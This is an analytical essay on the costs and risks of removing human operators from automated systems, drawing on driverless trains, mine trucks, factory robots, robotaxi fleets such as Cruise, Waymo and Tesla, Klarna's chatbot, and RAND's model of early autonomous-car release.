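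According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021), a wire that carried the direction command to the train's motors had rubbed against a steel edge until it broke. Without a new command, the motors used the last direction stored in memory, which was towards the buffer. The equipment that confirmed the direction to the control system checked a different wire, which still worked. The train had no effective way to detect that it was moving backwards, and dispatchers received no alarm before it left.

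The wire had broken on an earlier trip that evening. The train then ran normally in the other direction, because that direction used another wire. Trains of this type had carried passengers for more than eight years without anyone noticing the weakness in the design. Investigators blamed this partly on the railway, the train maker and the equipment maker, which hadn't properly agreed on the specifications or looked for hazards before they designed the train.

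A driver, or a simple device that compared the direction of the wheels with the command, would almost certainly have detected the train setting off backwards, probably in time to brake. The designers apparently never listed this check as a job for the machine because it is such an obvious part of driving. Before they remove an operator, engineers need to find out everything the operator does, including anything nobody has written down.

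Platform doors can also injure passengers. *Woman dies after incident at Shanghai metro* (Zhou, 2022) reports that a closing platform door caught an elderly woman on Shanghai's Line 15 in January 2022, and that she later died. The line runs at grade 4 automation (Railway Gazette, 2021). A guard looking along the platform might have seen her, although doors also catch people on staffed lines.

We can't tell from these accidents whether driverless metros are safer overall. To find out, someone would have to compare injuries per passenger on driverless and staffed lines of similar age, because newer trains and platform doors could otherwise account for much of any difference.

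### Why open railways lag behind

Most railways can't separate their track so thoroughly. They have level crossings and thousands of kilometres of unfenced track. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) calls driverless operation on main lines "still an unsolved challenge" and says fencing the track isn't economically justifiable. A driverless train on these lines therefore has to detect obstacles itself, as a robotaxi does.

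The system also has to detect obstacles from much further away. A train that travels at 160 kilometres per hour and slows by 0.7 metres per second every second needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop. The system must also work out whether a distant object is on the train's track or beside it, which *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) identifies as a difference from cars.

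Human drivers often can't stop in time, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a machine always do so. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) proposes measuring how well train drivers detect obstacles and using the results as the target for approval. Railways require a new system to be at least as safe as the old one, and these measurements would give them a human benchmark for that rule. French railways plan to apply the rule to driverless trains, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021).

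Drivers also notice when they have hit something, so an automated train needs another way to detect a collision. The dragging in San Francisco showed that a vehicle that drives safely may still be dangerous after a collision. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) describes work on detection for trains, which has only reached a feasibility study.

Money is another obstacle. *DATO Business Case* (van den Berg, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), a European study of rail automation, found that projects so far had mixed success, often because costs and benefits fell on different organisations. A metro operator that owns its track and trains can pay for platform doors and keep the savings on staff. On many main lines, one company owns the track and another runs the trains, so each may wait for the other to pay.

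### How reliable must a safety device be?

Even when engineers can keep people away from a machine, they have to decide how much to trust the safeguard that separates them. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four safety integrity levels. Each limits how often a safety function may fail in a way that leaves people unprotected.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure if it runs nonstop |
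|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

These rates apply to functions that work continuously or that people need more than once a year. For a function that people need less often, the standard limits the chance that it fails when needed, from 1 in 10 at level 1 to 1 in 10,000 at level 4.

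When a worker opens the gate in the fence around a factory robot, a switch must cut power to the robot before the worker can reach it. ISO 13849, a related standard for machinery, bases the required reliability of this safety function on how badly the robot could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could usually get out of the way if the function failed.

Suppose the robot could crush someone, so the injury would be serious. The answers to the other two questions then give these results, which I've converted to approximate IEC 61508 levels.

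| | People can usually get clear | People usually can't get clear |
|---|---|---|
| Workers seldom enter | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Workers enter often | Level 2 | Level 3 |

A fast robot that workers approach many times an hour needs a level 3 gate. If engineers limit the robot to a slow speed whenever the gate is open, a worker has time to step back, and level 2 is enough. If they also move the controls outside the fence, so workers rarely need to go in, level 1 is enough. As with metros, each change to the surroundings lets engineers use a safety device that is allowed to fail ten times as often.

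If the gate stops the robot when nobody is there, the factory loses output, but the failure doesn't count as dangerous. Because a stopped robot is harmless, an engineer can design the system so that most faults, such as a cut wire, stop the robot.

### Why learned software doesn't fit

Engineers can estimate how often switches and relays fail by testing large numbers of them. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that, for software, the standards rely on prescribed methods and an independent check of the work. Aviation relies on development assurance in much the same way.

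Those methods assume that someone can write down what the software should do and check the code against it. Nobody can write a complete definition of what a person looks like to a camera, so developers train a neural network on examples instead. This produces millions of numbers that a reviewer can't read like ordinary code. The network can miss a person in an unusual costume even when no part has broken. To estimate the hourly rate of such errors, engineers would have to know how often those costumes appear.

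According to *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024), passing the same tests is also weaker evidence of safety for learned software than for ordinary software.

Standards bodies are responding slowly. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to cars, doesn't explicitly mention deep neural networks. A newer document, ISO PAS 8800, addresses their weaknesses directly and recommends redundancy and robustness testing. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) still concludes that existing standards don't fully cover the problem. According to *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), a framework called AMLAS helps developers build a safety case for a learned component, but if the component's failure rate is unknown, organising the safety case well won't establish it.

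Engineers usually get around this by keeping learned software out of the safety function. A neural network can decide how a robot picks up a part, as long as an ordinary switch cuts the power when the gate opens. This approach fails when the safety function is to recognise danger, as it is for a robotaxi or a train on an unfenced track.

### Driverless trucks in mines

Mining companies use driverless trucks to carry ore and waste around open pits. They close the trucks' working area to the public and restrict which staff may enter. Staff vehicles in the area send their positions to the control system, so the trucks don't rely entirely on their own sensors to avoid them. Western Australia's mining regulator told Fully Loaded, a trucking publication, that operators still run the systems remotely from control rooms at the mines and in Perth.

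Rio Tinto said each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more than a staffed one in 2017, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. It also said the trucks had caused no injuries since it introduced them. The extra hours are plausible, because a truck without a driver doesn't stop for meals or shift changes. But the figures are the company's own, and it may have put driverless trucks in the mines that suited them best.

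WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a case where separation failed. A control-room operator on a night shift directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection while a person was approaching in a water cart. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had put up a sign or marked it on the ground, so the cart driver didn't know that the truck would turn, and the vehicles collided. The driver needed the same map as the truck. Better driving software might not have helped, because the truck was following its assigned route.

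In another case, a communications trailer failed and two driverless trucks stopped, as designed. The mine sent two operators to recover them by hand. As the operators tried to board, both trucks drove forward, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*. Neither person was hurt. An exclusion zone protects people only while they stay out of it, and they have to go in when something breaks. WorkSafe WA therefore tells mines to define the states in which a truck is safe to approach, and to make those states recognisable to someone standing next to it.

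In March 2019, two driverless trucks at BHP's Jimblebar mine, travelling at 27 and 14 kilometres per hour, collided on a road that heavy rain had made slippery. No one was nearby, so the collision damaged only the trucks. Mining Technology reported that the state's code of practice gave no specific guidance on heavy rain, only a general statement about suspending work in bad weather. A driver would have felt the wheels slip, so a mine without drivers needs sensors or staff to detect when a road is no longer safe.

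### General Motors' robots

Factories can also fence off their machines. This protects workers well, but it doesn't ensure that a robot can do its job.

In the early 1980s, General Motors (GM) was losing customers to Japanese carmakers and blamed its labour costs. It planned to go from 302 robots in 1980 to 14,000 by the end of the decade, according to Assembly Magazine. *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*, by Armstrong and Shah, describes GM's plan to put 4,000 of them in a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan.

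The best-known result was the Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985. Robots painted and assembled cars, unmanned trucks followed buried cables to deliver parts, and cameras and lasers checked the work. According to an analyst's account repeated in IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile*, painting robots sprayed each other, software faults stopped the lines for hours, and computers sent wrong instructions that put body parts on the wrong cars.

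A year after it opened, the plant was still running at half its capacity, according to a history on the University of Texas website that cites a 1991 article in *The Economist*. People still had to supervise the machines, and the new system made this harder because the monitoring computers produced more data than workers had time to read. As a result, workers couldn't adjust the robots quickly enough.

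GM reversed some of the automation. The plant manager, Larry Tibbitts, told IndustryWeek that removing unproved and misapplied technology improved production, but he gave more credit to involving the workers. Defects per vehicle fell by 73% between 1986 and 1991. GM also scaled back its plans for Saturn, a new car company it had intended as a showcase for high technology. Its president said, "You can't start it out with a big-bang approach," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*.

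GM also seems to have misunderstood its problem. At a plant in Fremont, California, that GM owned jointly with Toyota, Toyota's managers left out most of the new machinery. They organised workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a fault. The plant matched the productivity of GM's high-tech factories, according to the University of Texas' *Failure Reasons*. GM could therefore have got the same output without automation, but its new factories were performing badly, so the comparison doesn't show that automation can't help.

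### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla later bought the Fremont plant and built the Model 3 there. Tesla had simplified the car to suit automation, with one standard body frame compared with more than 80 versions for the Model S. In 2017 it tried to automate much of the remaining work, including the assembly of battery modules, the movement of parts and some steps of final assembly.

Tesla built only 2,425 Model 3s in the last quarter of 2017. In one week at the end of March 2018 it built 2,020, short of its target of 2,500, according to Fortune (2018). Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said a "crazy complex network of conveyor belts" hadn't worked and the company had removed it. Tesla also used a robot, known as Fluffer Bot, to place fibreglass mats on battery packs. "We automated some pretty silly things," Musk told investors, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018). A soft mat is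 easy for a person to pick up but hard for a robot, because it changes shape.

Tesla (2018) admitted to shareholders that "we made a mistake by adding too much automation too quickly". It brought back manual or partly automated work in sections of the battery line, the parts system and two steps of final assembly. For months, the battery line had limited how many cars Tesla could make. Tesla expected the partly automated lines to let it make enough modules for 5,000 cars a week, even before a new fully automated line arrived from Germany. In April it reached 2,270 cars a week.

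Automation didn't cause all of the shortfall, since Tesla was also launching a new car with new technology. The company said that automation worked well in body welding and most of final assembly, and that it spared workers awkward lifting. It described the return to manual work as temporary. These are Tesla's own claims, but they fit the narrower view that its mistake was to remove people from every step at once, including steps where it hadn't shown that the machines could keep up.

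A carmaker that removes workers too early can bring them back with fairly little loss compared with an airline or a hospital that discovers its mistake through deaths. It also notices the mistake within days, because it can count the cars coming off the line. Both companies could have tried each automated step alongside the manual one, but they installed the machines first and discovered the problem in full production.

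### Factories without people

Some factories now run for long periods with nobody on the production floor. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has said for years that parts of its factories can run unattended for weeks. In 2024 the Chinese company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing that it said could run around the clock without production workers. Both claims come from companies that want to advertise their technology.

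If these accounts are accurate, full automation is possible when a factory makes similar products from parts that robots can handle easily, though engineers and maintenance staff still look after the machines. This refines the lesson from GM and Tesla, which gave their robots a much wider range of tasks before making them reliable.

Forty years after the first attempt, people still run the line at GM's Hamtramck plant, which is now called Factory Zero and builds electric vehicles. In June 2026, *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City* (Weber, 2026) reported that GM had installed collaborative robots there, which are designed to share a workspace with people. The Miami Herald put the number at about 50 and said they work beside the people who attach body panels. The union objects because GM had already cut more than 1,000 jobs at the plant.

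## What does removing the human too early cost in output and money?

A company that runs a robotaxi with a safety driver still pays someone to sit in the car, as a taxi firm would, and also pays for sensors, computers and engineers. When Tesla launched in Houston in April 2026, only about a dozen of its robotaxis ran without a supervisor inside, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026). The rest probably cost more to run than ordinary taxis.

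Suppose a supervisor and a remote worker each cost the company $30 an hour, including benefits.

| Staffing | Labour cost per vehicle hour | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor per car | $30 | None |
| One remote worker per 5 cars | $6 | 80% |
| One remote worker per 40 cars | $0.75 | 97.5% |

Most of the saving comes from removing the person from the car. Going from 5 cars per worker to 40 saves only another $5.25.

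These ratios depend on how often the cars request help. Suppose each request takes three minutes, and the company leaves its workers free half the time so that cars seldom have to wait. Each worker then handles ten requests an hour, and each request costs $3. A car that requests help once every four hours costs 75 cents an hour in remote labour, and one that requests it twice an hour costs $6. At ten requests an hour, every car needs its own worker again, and the company saves nothing on labour.

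Some problems also need a person at the car. Spending two hours recovering a stuck robotaxi costs $60, the same as handling 20 requests. If every car got stuck once per 20 hours of service, recovery would add $3 per vehicle hour, four times the cost of remote labour at one worker per 40 cars.

### How many cars does one remote worker handle?

In November 2023, a month after its San Francisco crash, Cruise said it typically had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reports that the cars were getting help 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, one assistant working without pause could have served 33 cars. Cruise had about twice as many assistants as that would require, presumably because requests sometimes overlap.

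At Cruise's staffing ratio and a wage of $30 an hour, remote help costs between $1.50 and $2 per vehicle hour. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars needed help so rarely that reducing it further wouldn't save much. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* also argues that requests a few times an hour don't hurt commercial viability. Both seem right about wages on an ordinary day, but a fleet that needs help this often is more likely to overwhelm its staff during a blackout.

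Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty and 3,000 cars on 17 February 2026, or one agent per 43 cars. That is far more cars per agent than Cruise had, partly because it counts the whole fleet, including cars that are parked or charging. The fleet drives just over four million miles a week. If cars in service average 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 are on the road at any moment, or 23 per agent.

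The same figures show why companies are keen to remove the driver. Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, so its agents spend less than two minutes on duty per ride. At $30 an hour, that time would cost about 90 cents. At 15 miles per hour, each ride takes up about 40 minutes of a car's time, including the empty miles between passengers, so a safety driver at the same wage would cost about $20 per ride. Across the fleet, the difference is more than $7 million a week.

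Waymo's actual wage bill may be lower, because about half of its agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios. Senator Edward J. Markey's office criticised this arrangement because those agents need only a local driving licence and have a slower connection to the cars. The calculation also leaves out cleaners, depot workers and engineers, whom the company needs either way.

### What can go wrong, and who pays?

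A company that removes the supervisor too early saves the supervisor's wages but may lose money in other ways. Its customers and other people on the road may lose too.

| Loss | Who mostly pays at first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and rework | The company | Tesla put workers back on its Model 3 battery line |
| Service suspensions | The company and its customers | Waymo stopped service in six cities because of flooding |
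| Poor service | Customers | A 20-minute trip in Dallas took nearly two hours |
| Delay to others | Other road users | At least 100 Baidu cars stalled on roads in Wuhan |
| Recalls | The company | Cruise recalled 950 cars, and Waymo up to 3,791 |
| Lawsuits and fines | The company | Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine |
| Lost permits and trust | The company, its investors and perhaps its competitors | Cruise lost its driverless permits in California |

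The official penalties can be small. According to a headline in AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024), Cruise would pay a fine for lying about a crash. The fine was less than Cruise was losing every three hours in 2024. A software recall may also be cheap to carry out, though finding a working fix can take months of engineering.

Delaying other people can be expensive without the cost appearing in the company's accounts. Suppose a stalled robotaxi holds up 200 people for five minutes each. Together they lose about 17 hours, worth roughly $330 at $20 an hour. The company would have to run a car without a supervisor for 11 hours to save that much in wages. If its cars caused a jam like this more than once per 11 hours of service, removing the supervisor would be a net loss to society even if the company made money from it.

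### Two hours to cross Dallas

Reporters who tried Tesla's service in the spring of 2026 found that it could waste a lot of a passenger's time. For Reuters' *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026), one of them requested a five-mile trip from a Dallas university to City Hall at 4:55 on a Monday afternoon. Uber was offering a 22-minute ride after an 8-minute wait. The Tesla trip went like this:

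- The reporter searched for 36 minutes before the app offered a car.
- The car was 19 minutes away.
- It avoided the main motorway and took nearly 35 minutes on surface streets.
- It stopped in a car park 15 minutes' walk from City Hall, because the area was "restricted", though it was on Tesla's own service map.

In Austin, a reporter checked the app eight times a day for three weeks in April. The wait was longer than 15 minutes about half the time, and no car was available in 27% of checks.

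Slow trips also reduce what each car produces. Suppose a taxi with a driver earns $40 an hour from 20-minute trips. If a driverless taxi takes 35 minutes for the same trips at the same fares, it earns about $23 an hour. The company saves about $29 an hour in labour but loses about $17 in fares, which cancels more than half of the saving.

It isn't clear that Tesla's long waits came from removing people too early. Tesla had only about 50 cars in Austin, compared with more than 250 for Waymo, and some of the Teslas still had monitors. Musk told investors that the company was taking a "cautious approach" to avoid injuries. Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi’s ‘convenience issues’ are hiding the real safety bottleneck* (2026) reports that he named safety validation as the limiting factor. If so, customers waited because Tesla was being cautious and holding back cars it didn't yet trust. The fleet has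 grown a lot since then.

The faults during the rides are better evidence that the cars weren't ready to replace a driver. On another trip, the car missed the same left turn four times, where a taxi driver would probably have made it the first time. "Do not enter" signs on a nearby motorway ramp apparently confused the car, and it made the turn soon after the reporter described the problem to a remote attendant.

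### What did General Motors lose on Cruise?

GM bought Cruise in 2016 for at least $1 billion and at one point planned for it to bring in $1 billion a year by 2025, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. In December 2024, fourteen months after the San Francisco crash, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. Its finance chief, Paul Jacobson, told investors that GM had invested $10 billion, S&P Global reports.

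Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* (2024) gives a different breakdown, in which GM invested $2.4 billion and operating losses since 2016 exceeded $10 billion on revenue of less than $500 million. These figures probably count much of the same money, so we shouldn't add them together.

It would be wrong to treat the whole $10 billion as the price of removing the driver too early. GM (2025) reported these results for Cruise's last two years:

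| Millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 102 | 257 |
| Adjusted loss | 2,695 | 1,701 |
| Restructuring charges, not included in the adjusted loss | 478 | 1,103 |

Lost fares were a tiny part of the damage. Cruise's revenue more than doubled in the year after it took its driverless taxis off the road. GM also subtracted $256 million of 2024 revenue from its accounts as business between its own divisions, which suggests that Cruise earned almost all its revenue from GM rather than from passengers.

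The restructuring charges, about $1.6 billion in all, are more relevant. GM attributes them to the 2023 pause in Cruise's operations, the indefinite delay of a new vehicle called the Origin, and the plan to merge Cruise's engineers with its own. It doesn't give separate amounts, so we can't tell how much the pause cost.

Cruise also lost $1.7 billion in 2024 without returning to driverless taxi service. It had lost even more in 2023, when its cars carried passengers for most of the year, so the suspension didn't create these losses, but it meant GM got less for its money. Cruise's adjusted losses from October 2023 to the end of 2024 came to about $2.5 billion, so most of the $10 billion had probably been spent before the crash.

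GM might have left the business even without the crash. Cruise was spending about $2 billion a year on a service with few paying customers, and GM (2024) blamed the time and money it would take to expand, along with growing competition, without mentioning the crash. But the crash probably made both problems worse, because Cruise lost its permits and faced federal investigations while Waymo kept expanding.

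I'd guess that the crash and its aftermath directly cost GM between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars. The lost chance to own a successful robotaxi company could be worth much more, or nothing. For comparison, keeping a safety driver in all 950 cars Cruise recalled, day and night for a year, would have cost about $250 million at $30 an hour.

### So-so automation

Even if nothing goes badly wrong, replacing a worker may bring very little gain. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain why in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). Automation displaces the people who used to do a task, but it also lowers costs, which can raise demand and create work in the tasks that people still do. This second effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. With what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies, the machine is only slightly cheaper, so the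 worker still loses the job but hardly anyone gains.

Suppose a taxi ride costs $25, including $15 for the driver. If equipment and remote staff replace the driver for $14, the ride costs $24, a saving of only 4%. If they do it for $3, the ride costs $13, and many more people can afford to take taxis. The driver loses the same $15 in both cases.

Removing people too early can make a promising technology so-so for a while, because remote staff, recovery crews and repairs use up the savings. It can also cause a net loss. If the $14 replacement causes $2 of delay to other road users per ride, the true cost of the ride rises to $26, which is $1 more than with a driver. The company still saves $1 by removing the driver, so it has a reason to do so even though this makes people poorer on average.

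### The productivity J-curve

Automation that causes losses early on may still succeed. New technology often needs new procedures, software and skills, and developing these takes staff time and money before they produce anything. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021).

Suppose a company's 100 workers make 1,000 products a year. The company moves ten of them to redesigning the production line for a year, and output falls to 900. Measured productivity drops by 10% because the statistics count the ten workers but not the better line they are building. The next year, all 100 workers use the new line and make 1,200 products, so measured productivity is 20% higher than at the start. On a graph, it dips and then rises above its old level, like the letter J.

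"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software would make American productivity 15.9% higher than the official figures at the end of 2017.

On this view, some of a robotaxi company's losses are the cost of learning how to run the service. That justifies spending money early, but not removing the supervisor early. A company can learn a lot about its software with a driver on board. It has to remove the driver to learn some other things, such as how remote staff cope with real passengers and stuck cars, but it can start with ten cars instead of a thousand. The argument also doesn't cover harm to people who haven't invested in the company, such as those hurt when a car hits them or blocks an ambulance.

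### How to tell the two apart

A good investment and a so-so technology can look the same at the bottom of the J-curve, though some kinds of evidence can distinguish them later.

| Evidence | So-so automation | Investment that is paying off |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours per ride, including remote and recovery staff | Stay about the same as the service grows | Fall |
| A fault that the company has fixed | Keeps returning | Stays fixed |
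| A new city | Has as many problems as the last one | Has fewer from the start |
| If the service closes | Little of value is left | The software, data or skills make money elsewhere |

A company should say in advance how quickly it expects these measures to improve. Otherwise it can always claim that the improvement is a year away. It should also compare results from similar streets, since staff hours per ride could fall just because the company has stopped serving difficult ones.

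Outsiders can rarely apply the first test, because robotaxi companies keep the frequency of remote help secret.

Cruise partly passes the last test. GM kept the work of Cruise's engineers for driver-assistance features in cars it sells to the public, and its chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors that Cruise's five million driverless miles would be useful there. If those features sell well, some of the $10 billion was an investment. The accounts don't show how much. They listed Cruise's goodwill and other intangible assets at $570 million at the end of 2024, but accounting rules treat much research spending as an expense even when it creates something useful.

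### Did Klarna really reverse course?

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, has given a less dramatic account of its use of AI than the well-known story that it replaced people with AI and then regretted it.

In February 2024, Klarna said its new chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents and would improve profits by $40 million that year, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI, which supplied the technology, lists the results from the first month:

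- The chatbot had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats.
- Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents.
- Repeat inquiries fell by 25%.
- Customers solved their problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before.

Some of this may be because the chatbot got the easier questions. A customer asking when a payment is due needs less time than one disputing a fraudulent charge. Repeat inquiries are a better measure, because people usually come back if the answer was wrong, although some give up. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the chatbot, found it "underwhelming" and thought it worked mainly as a filter in front of human support, according to Fortune (2025).

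In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality" (PYMNTS, *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*). He promised that customers would always be able to speak to a person.

The admission was real, but the pilot began with only two agents, who could work from home and log in when they liked. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that Siemiatkowski hoped agents like these would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna was using through outside contractors. So Klarna had never removed people from customer service altogether. The figure of 700 measured the chatbot's workload, not job losses.

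Reports also disagree about how Klarna's own workforce shrank. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay* says it fell from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025 because Klarna stopped hiring and didn't replace people who left. CX Dive (2025), a trade publication, says Klarna also laid off workers. Neither account explains much about changes in customer service staffing, because contractors employed so many of the agents.

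Klarna's use of the chatbot kept growing after the supposed reversal. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski told investors that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents, about a fifth more than at first, and had saved the company $60 million. The savings figure is Klarna's own, and if it counts only wages, it leaves out any revenue lost from customers who left because of bad service.

Klarna (2026) reports that revenue rose 27% to $1.042 billion and adjusted operating income more than tripled to $91 million in the second quarter of 2026. These results don't show what the chatbot contributed, because they also depend on how much people borrow and whether they pay it back. To find out, Klarna could send randomly chosen customers to a person instead of the chatbot, then compare how many in each group come back with the same problem and how many stop using Klarna.

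## What does waiting cost, and how can the two costs be weighed?

While a robotaxi company waits to remove its supervisors, people keep driving themselves, and some of them crash. In 2024, 39,345 people died on American roads, about 108 a day, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by the Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. But one company's delay accounts for only the harm that its own cars would have prevented. That harm is roughly the number of miles people drive instead, multiplied by the difference in harm per mile between human drivers and the automated cars.

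Suppose a fleet would have driven 200 million miles in a year at half the human rate of serious-injury crashes. At the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, a year's delay would result in 21 more such crashes.

### RAND's case for releasing cars early

In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared a policy that allows automated cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. They tested these policies in 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of those futures.

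| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of American miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all the futures. In the long term, it never saved fewer lives and often saved over half a million more, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). Waiting saved nearly as many lives only if cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

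They thought the 10% threshold might be too permissive, given what people expect of machines, and suggested a middle ground. Kalra's husband was president of the self-driving company Nuro. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the report.

The figure of 1.1 million is a result of chosen assumptions, not a forecast. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) explain that users supply assumptions about how fast people will adopt the cars and how fast the cars will improve, and the model calculates the deaths that would result.

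### Which assumptions matter most?

A much simpler calculation gives almost the same ratio between the two futures. Suppose that 40,000 people a year would die on American roads without automated cars, and that adoption and safety both rise linearly.

| Rough calculation | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020, 90% safer by 2035 | 840,000 |
| Release in 2020, but only 10% safer until 2040, then 90% | 740,000 |
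| Release in 2020, but a backlash stops all use from 2025 to 2045 | 300,000 |
| Release in 2040, 80% of miles after 30 years | 430,000 |
| Release in 2040, 80% of miles after 10 years | 720,000 |

In this version, early release saves about 410,000 more lives than late release. Faster learning accounts for only about 100,000 of them. The rest come from earlier adoption, because by 2040 the early cars already drive 40% of all miles. If people switched to the better cars within ten years of a late release, most of the advantage of early release would disappear.

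A backlash could reverse the result. In the Transport Topics article *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, Groves said the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years" if the public wasn't ready for deaths. In the table, I assume that adoption restarts from zero after that pause, with cars that are 90% safer. Early release saves fewer lives than waiting in that case, but it is still the better choice unless the chance of such a backlash is above about 75%. A shorter pause would do less damage.

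### What has happened since 2017?

Level 4 cars did not go on general sale in 2020, and Scanlon and colleagues report that companies still run them mainly in commercial fleets. If adoption had grown in a straight line, automated cars would now drive about 12% of American miles. Adoption usually starts more slowly than that, but Waymo drives only about one American mile in 16,000.

Yet Waymo, with a fleet of a few thousand cars, reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than its human benchmark. Rapid improvement without widespread deployment therefore looks more plausible than it did in 2017. But RAND's model counted deaths, and Waymo's death rate is still uncertain. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, although Waymo wasn't directly responsible for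 either.

The US traffic death rate rose from 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in 2013 to 1.20 in 2024, so safe automated cars could still prevent many deaths.

The backlash that Kalra and Groves feared has so far hit one company harder than the rest of the industry. Cruise lost its permits after the San Francisco crash and later closed, while Waymo kept expanding. But the woman in that crash survived, and the public might react differently if a driverless car killed a child through its own obvious error.

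### Would early release save lives sooner?

Kalra told Transport Topics that society lets inexperienced people drive because they need time on the road to become good at it. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* uses the same comparison to argue for caution. Young drivers are a small share of all drivers and usually mature within a few years. But a company could fill a city with cars that drive like 18-year-olds, making the roads more dangerous until the software improved.

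More cars help engineers find rare problems, but a fleet ten times as large probably doesn't help them improve the system ten times as fast. Once engineers have found a fault in one car, they may learn very little from the next hundred cars with the same fault. They also have to fix the faults they find, and Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after several updates.

One critic told Professional Engineering that new kinds of crash could also make people less willing to accept the cars, even if they crashed less often than human drivers. Groves admitted that this might be a problem, but replied that real driving would bring improvements that developers couldn't achieve otherwise.

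The people at risk may not be those who benefit. Koopman imagines robotaxis that are perfectly safe for affluent passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians who can't afford to ride in them.

Supporters of early release can point to airbags. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 American lives between 1975 and 2017, while inflating airbags had killed about 320 people by the start of 2009. Carmakers redesigned airbags as they learned more, and many more people would have died if they had waited for a perfect one. But airbags mostly endanger people inside the car, who are also the people they protect.

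Koopman wouldn't delay self-driving cars just to improve their average safety further once they are no worse than human drivers on average and meet his other conditions. Britain's "careful and competent" standard would probably rule out a car only 10% safer than the average human driver.

A government that wants fewer deaths also has alternatives to automated cars. Zipper recommends speed limiters, smaller vehicles, traffic cameras and safer streets, many of them cheap and proven. He notes that Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death, and neither has robotaxis. RAND's *The Road to Zero* recommends faster adoption of driver-assistance technology and roads designed so that a driver's mistake doesn't kill anyone.

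Zipper acknowledges that a city can do these things and allow robotaxis too, but he worries that politicians will use the promise of automated cars as an excuse to put off unpopular changes. He also calculates that if cars 20% safer than human drivers led to 30% more driving, crashes would rise by 4%, which is correct only if automated cars drive every mile.

### What can a small pilot reveal?

RAND's comparison is based on cars whose safety is known. A company about to remove its first supervisors doesn't know how safe its cars are, and it also has options between full release and waiting.

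Suppose there is a 70% chance that the machine has half the human rate of serious-injury crashes and a 30% chance that it has triple the human rate.

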